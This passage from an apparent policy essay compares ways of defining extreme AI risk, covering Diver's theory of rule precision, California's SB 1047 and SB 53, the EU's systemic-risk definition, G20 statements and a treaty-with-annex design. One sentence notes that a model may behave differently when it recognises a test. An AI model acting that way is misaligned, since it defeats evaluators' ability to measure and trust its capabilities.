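The EU's finding would therefore be labelled as a regional addition, much like the EU's extra classes for chemicals. California could accept the European classification of the virus risk and disregard the one on elections. If enough countries later adopted compatible criteria for manipulation, the body maintaining the definition could move manipulation into the core.

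## Trade-offs between precision, political acceptability and enforceability

A definition precise enough for regulators to rely on each other's findings may be too precise for most governments to accept, because every figure in a layered definition gives some government a reason to object. Negotiators could agree sooner on a phrase such as "severe risk", but companies could not tell what it required, and courts would struggle to enforce it.

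### What makes a rule precise

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver divided precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if all readers understand its words the same way, accessible if they can apply it without great effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

His main example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose an aviation agency wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could ban everyone over 60, ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements. Everybody understands the age limit, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" seems closer to the agency's aim, but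 two doctors could apply it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but using them would take a lot of work.

Definitions of extreme AI risk involve the same choice. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations resembles the age limit, the EU's definition of systemic risk resembles "unreasonable risk", and a full set of capability tests resembles the tables. Diver also warns that adding a list of factors to a vague rule does little to clarify it unless the list defines and weights each factor. The EU's Code of Practice has this weakness because it lists six characteristics of systemic risk, such as speed and irreversibility, but leaves companies to weigh them.

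Diver groups the costs that depend on a rule's precision into four kinds:

total cost = non-compliance + wrong classifications + reaching agreement + applying the rule

Suppose a regulator has to sort 100 models. A compute threshold costs $10,000 per model to apply and misclassifies 15, while expert assessment costs $400,000 per model and misclassifies five. Expert assessment costs $39 million more in total and avoids ten mistakes, so it is worth the money if those mistakes would have cost more than $3.9 million each on average. An unnecessary transparency report would probably cost a developer much less than that, but overlooking a model that helps someone start an epidemic would cost far more.

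The best degree of precision therefore depends on what the rule is for. Diver observes that rules for granting licences tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, because officials have to predict how an applicant will behave and simple rules are often a poor basis for prediction. By the same reasoning, a regulator may need a flexible test to decide whether to designate a model, but developers need a clear one when deciding whether to report an incident.

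He also suggests a way to measure these qualities, although he considers it expensive and imperfect. Researchers would give people hypothetical cases and ask them to apply the rule. The share of people who agreed would measure transparency, the share who gave the answer the rule's author wanted would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Governments could try this before adopting a shared definition of extreme risk. If officials from ten countries classified the same 20 incidents and agreed on only eight, the negotiators would know which words to fix.

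### Why governments agree to vague terms

Exact wording is harder to agree on when more people must approve it and their values differ more. Diver therefore expects legislatures to favour open-ended rules, especially if a smaller group will fill in the details later. The EU followed this pattern when Parliament and the member governments adopted a general definition of systemic risk and left a group of experts to draft the Code of Practice.

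Governments negotiating with each other have more reasons to be vague. Vague terms let them reach an agreement sooner and avoid committing to a rule that new technology might make useless or harmful. They also leave more decisions to each government's own officials and let governments with different aims sign the same text.

An international commitment can be soft in three ways. It may not be legally binding, its wording may be vague, or there may be no outside body with the power to interpret and enforce it. A commitment can be soft in one way and hard in another. The EU's definition of systemic risk is vague, but it is part of a binding law that the Commission and the courts interpret. The Code of Practice is more detailed but voluntary. The Seoul ministers' promise to identify thresholds for "severe" risk was soft in all three ways, so they could miss their deadline without breaking any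 law.

Vague wording makes it hard to show that a government has broken its promise. Suppose two countries agree to prevent "severe" AI risks, and one of them allows the release of a model that raises amateurs' chance of making a nerve agent from 5% to 9%. The other country can protest, but the agreement gives it no way to prove that an extra four percentage points is severe.

### What courts can enforce

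American courts can strike down a law if it is too vague for people to know what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Diver mentions a challenge to a university's ban on "misconduct", which critics said gave students too little guidance. He also describes a state judge who stopped a liquor board from refusing licences in the "public interest" until it adopted written rules explaining what that meant.

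Frontier AI laws are less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than a vague criminal law would be. The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that courts should tolerate more vagueness in business regulations and in laws with civil penalties, partly because companies can study the rules in advance and ask officials to clarify them. California's SB 53 imposes civil penalties on large companies with many lawyers. A developer could still argue that "material" risk is too vague, but asking a court to read the term narrowly would probably work better than asking it to strike down the law.

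The EU's courts apply a principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. Rules can still use general terms, since the courts can clarify them over time. Judges could settle the dispute over whether a systemic risk must be exclusive to the most advanced models or only greater because of them. Until they do, a developer that followed a reasonable reading would have a good argument against a large fine.

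Fines for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. Companies will have more reason to dispute the meaning of the European definition, so the Commission needs clear wording more than California does.

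Officials can usually enforce California's SB 53 without proving that a model is dangerous. The state's attorney general could instead show that a large developer failed to publish or follow its safety framework. A false statement about catastrophic risk is harder to punish because the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that tested its model carefully and wrongly concluded that it posed no catastrophic risk would probably not owe a penalty.

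The EU's presumption of systemic risk shifts part of the burden of proof. The provider has to rebut the presumption if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the Commission has to justify designating a model below that threshold. The threshold can therefore be useful in court even if it is a poor measure of danger.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the state's vetoed SB 1047 provided for a "positive safety determination" if a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, with a margin for error. Proving that a model lacks a capability can be much harder than proving that a test found one, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

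### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The final version of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), was less precise than SB 53 about harm but would have had much stronger effects:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
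| Damage | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | More than $1 billion |
| Harms outside the listed pathways | Other grave harms of "comparable severity" | None |
| Effect on release | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
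| Changes to the compute threshold | By a state agency | By the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered new models only if their training compute cost more than $100 million. The maximum penalty for a first offence would have been 10% of that cost, or more than $10 million even for the cheapest covered model. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, undergo an independent audit every year.

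In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a test based on cost and compute could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

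Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still applied regardless of the setting in which people use a model. His objection to the threshold therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more. In its committee analysis, the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

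Newsom may also have found the evidence for SB 53 more convincing. After the veto he commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which recommended that legislators focus on risks beyond those society already accepted from older technologies such as search engines. It also recommended a way to replace the measures in a definition, as well as update the numbers. SB 53 partly follows that advice, because the annual review of its definitions can recommend tests based on a model's capabilities.

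Legislators narrowed SB 53 further in September 2025 to address opponents' objections. According to the committee analysis, they removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covered. Anthropic supported the bill. Several industry groups still opposed it or wanted more amendments, though some may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

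California's definition of harm became both more precise and more acceptable. The second bill replaced a vague phrase with a number of casualties and dropped the open-ended category, but the state gave up some of the definition's coverage and most of its practical effect. A bill that combined a precise definition with a ban on release might have failed in 2025 too. This is only one case, and so much changed between the two bills that nobody can isolate the effect of the wording.

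### The G20's text and Britain's proposal

The G20's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a joint statement on September 2, 2026, calling on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while allowing for international discussions (G20, 2026). *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which the ministers adopted at the meeting, contains the same sentence.

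The G20 ministers' statement doesn't mention any extreme or catastrophic AI risk. It uses "systemic" only once, about weaknesses in supply chains, and repeatedly refers to "trustworthy" AI without defining the term. In *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), the host country's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". The ministers agreed on a text, but it leaves out the terms that would have been hardest to agree on.

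China's position at the meeting shows how much disagreement the text could accommodate. Jiang Chenghua, a vice minister of commerce, called for countries to coordinate their governance rules and technical standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He wanted a global framework with broad support and a leading role for the United Nations in setting standards. Governments that wanted common rules could cite the clause on international discussions, while those that opposed them could cite national sovereignty.

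The ministers were more open to interoperability than the sentence on sovereignty suggests. They said AI could help trading partners compare standards and safety data, and so reduce duplicate testing. They also supported standards that let companies meet a regulatory goal in different ways. A crosswalk or an agreement to share test results would fit this approach better than a common legal definition, because each government could still decide what to do with the results.

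Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on November 30, has four aims, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
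- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

These aims are general enough for many governments to accept, but they don't define a risk or an incident, or specify how fast "quick" is. By contrast, a British cybersecurity bill described in the same announcement would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain can set a deadline in its own law because Parliament has the power to do so and a regulator can enforce it, but at the G20 every other member would have to agree to the deadline.

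The UK's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The standards could supply some of the missing precision. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Agreeing on principles first could make British law easier to align with other countries' rules. But if the negotiations take years, Britain may spend that time without a precise agreement or an AI law of its own.

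### A narrow core, a broad definition or deliberate diversity

Shared definitions could start with a few extreme risks, because governments already agree on them and may not get a second chance to prevent them. Governments can agree that AI should not help terrorists make nerve agents without settling the limits of free speech. A narrow agreement can also grow. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, began with eight chemicals, and governments later extended it to nearly 100.

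Critics can reply that a narrow definition may stay narrow. New York and Illinois copied California's list of pathways, which omits mass manipulation, and each new copy makes the list harder to change. Officials may also treat harms outside the core as less important, even if those harms already affect millions of people.

Other laws can reduce that danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. A shared core would do little to weaken such laws if governments made clear that it was a minimum and did not replace them.

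Supporters of a broad definition, one that includes violations of rights and collective harms, can argue that a count of deaths leaves out some of the worst things AI could do. A model that corrupts an election may injure nobody, and a biased model used by thousands of employers could keep a whole group out of work. Each victim may have too little evidence, or lose too little money, to sue. A broad definition also needs less rewriting when an unexpected harm appears.

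The main difficulty with a broad definition is that governments disagree more about rights than about the dangers of poison. To agree on one, negotiators would probably need terms such as "harm to society", which regulators could apply in opposite ways. An authoritarian government might use the definition to demand that developers suppress political organising. Regulators would then learn very little from another country's assessment, even though both countries used the same words.

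This is a good reason to keep such harms out of a mandatory global core, but not out of every shared definition. Countries with similar protections for speech and against discrimination could agree on more detailed terms among themselves. The EU has done this for its member states.

Jurisdictions could adopt different rules on purpose, since a government that doesn't know which rule works may learn more if others try different ones. Three American states enacted the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and by the end of 2026 most of that year's Claude models were below it, which shows the danger of agreeing too soon. The EU's lower threshold and its power to designate models gave regulators something to compare with the American approach. The G20's Carolina Principles also support experiments, including regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision with exemptions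 from some rules.

Governments can learn from each other's regulatory experiments only if they record the results in comparable terms. Suppose one country reports 12 AI incidents a year and another reports 300. The second country may have weaker safety rules, or it may count minor failures that the first leaves out. Regulatory diversity is also less attractive when a mistake is irreversible or crosses borders. A country that tried going without controls on biological risk could not confine a resulting epidemic to its own territory.

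The argument for diversity is therefore stronger for duties than for measurement. California can require a published assessment, Illinois can add an audit and the EU can impose larger fines, while all three classify a given incident the same way. Their results would then help other governments choose among the approaches.

### Scoring four kinds of definition

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and are judgements, not measurements. A definition scores high on precision if different readers would reach the same answer when applying it, on acceptability if many governments would agree to its wording, and on enforceability if a regulator could show a court that a company's model or conduct met it.

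| | Precision | Acceptability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A casualty threshold, such as more than 50 people | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The EU's definition of systemic risk | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A diplomatic phrase, such as "severe risk" | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Anyone with the developer's records can check whether a model's total computation exceeds a compute threshold, although laws differ on what to include in the total, such as the computation used to make synthetic data. The EU and several American states have put compute thresholds into law, so legislators clearly accept the method, but they have chosen different numbers. A regulator could usually prove from the records that a model had exceeded the threshold, but without access to them it would have to rely on the developer or an outside estimate.

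The threshold scores best on precision and enforceability, but it may still cover the wrong models. In Diver's terms, it is transparent but not very congruent, and none of the three scores measures congruence. A government could therefore choose a clear, popular and easily enforced rule that fails to cover a dangerous model.

Deaths are fairly simple to count after an attack, but a developer applying a casualty threshold beforehand has to forecast how many people an attack might kill, and two careful experts could disagree about whether the same risk meets the threshold. The terms "serious injury" and "single incident" are also open to interpretation. A regulator could therefore enforce a duty to report a disaster much more easily than a duty to prevent one. Three American states have accepted a casualty threshold of 50, but it is harder to defend abroad, because a government has to explain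 why an attack that kills 40 people is not catastrophic.

Lawyers disagree about what "specific to" and "significant impact" mean in the EU's definition of systemic risk, which lowers its score for precision. EU legislators accepted the definition as part of a larger law for the single market, but South Korea, China and the American states have used different wording. Its enforceability comes more from institutions than from its wording, because the Commission can investigate and fine companies, and courts can gradually settle disputed terms. The same sentence in a treaty with no court or regulator would deserve a 1 or a 2 for enforceability.

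Nearly every government can accept the phrase "severe risk" because each can decide for itself what it covers. Even so, China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement that used it, so vague wording does not guarantee agreement. A court could not fairly fine a company for exceeding a level of risk that nobody had specified. The phrase can still help diplomats agree to meet, fund research or warn each other about an attack, none of which requires a court.

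Adding up the scores would be misleading, since the four definitions serve different purposes. California uses a compute threshold to decide which models it covers and a casualty threshold to decide which outcomes count. A treaty could use "severe risk" to state its purpose and leave both thresholds to a more detailed text.

### A general term with a precise annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general definition with a precise annex. The definition covers toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. The annex lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were not on the list when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the general definition already covered them. Member states agreed to add them to the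 annex in 2019.

The main text of an AI treaty might commit governments to preventing "severe risk" from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An annex could set out the tests, casualty bands and reporting deadlines.

The two layers could also have different legal effects. A company might be fined only for breaching the annex, so it would have fair warning of what it had to do. If a new danger met the general definition but was missing from the annex, the company might only have to notify the regulator and discuss safeguards. A company that passed the annex's tests could be presumed compliant unless the regulator produced new evidence to the contrary.

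This design makes it easier to agree on the main text, but governments still have to decide who can change the annex. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change recommended by the treaty's executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the members decide together. A similar rule for AI would keep the tests current, but it could also bind a government to a change that its legislature never debated. G20 members that want to preserve national sovereignty might insist on a veto, which would make the annex as slow to change as the treaty.

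An annex cannot settle disagreements about values either. Experts can measure how many voters believed a false message, but they cannot tell governments when political persuasion becomes a severe risk. Countries that want to cover manipulation could include it in the regional additions to a layered definition.

Some tests would also be dangerous to publish. A detailed list of the steps in making a virus that a model must not help with could guide an attacker to the most useful ones. Governments could keep those tests secret and publish only the subject and the passing score, but developers would then know less in advance about what they had to pass. An approved laboratory could ease the problem by running the secret tests before a model is released and telling the developer the result. But if the developer disputed a failing score, a court would need a way to examine the test without making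 it public.
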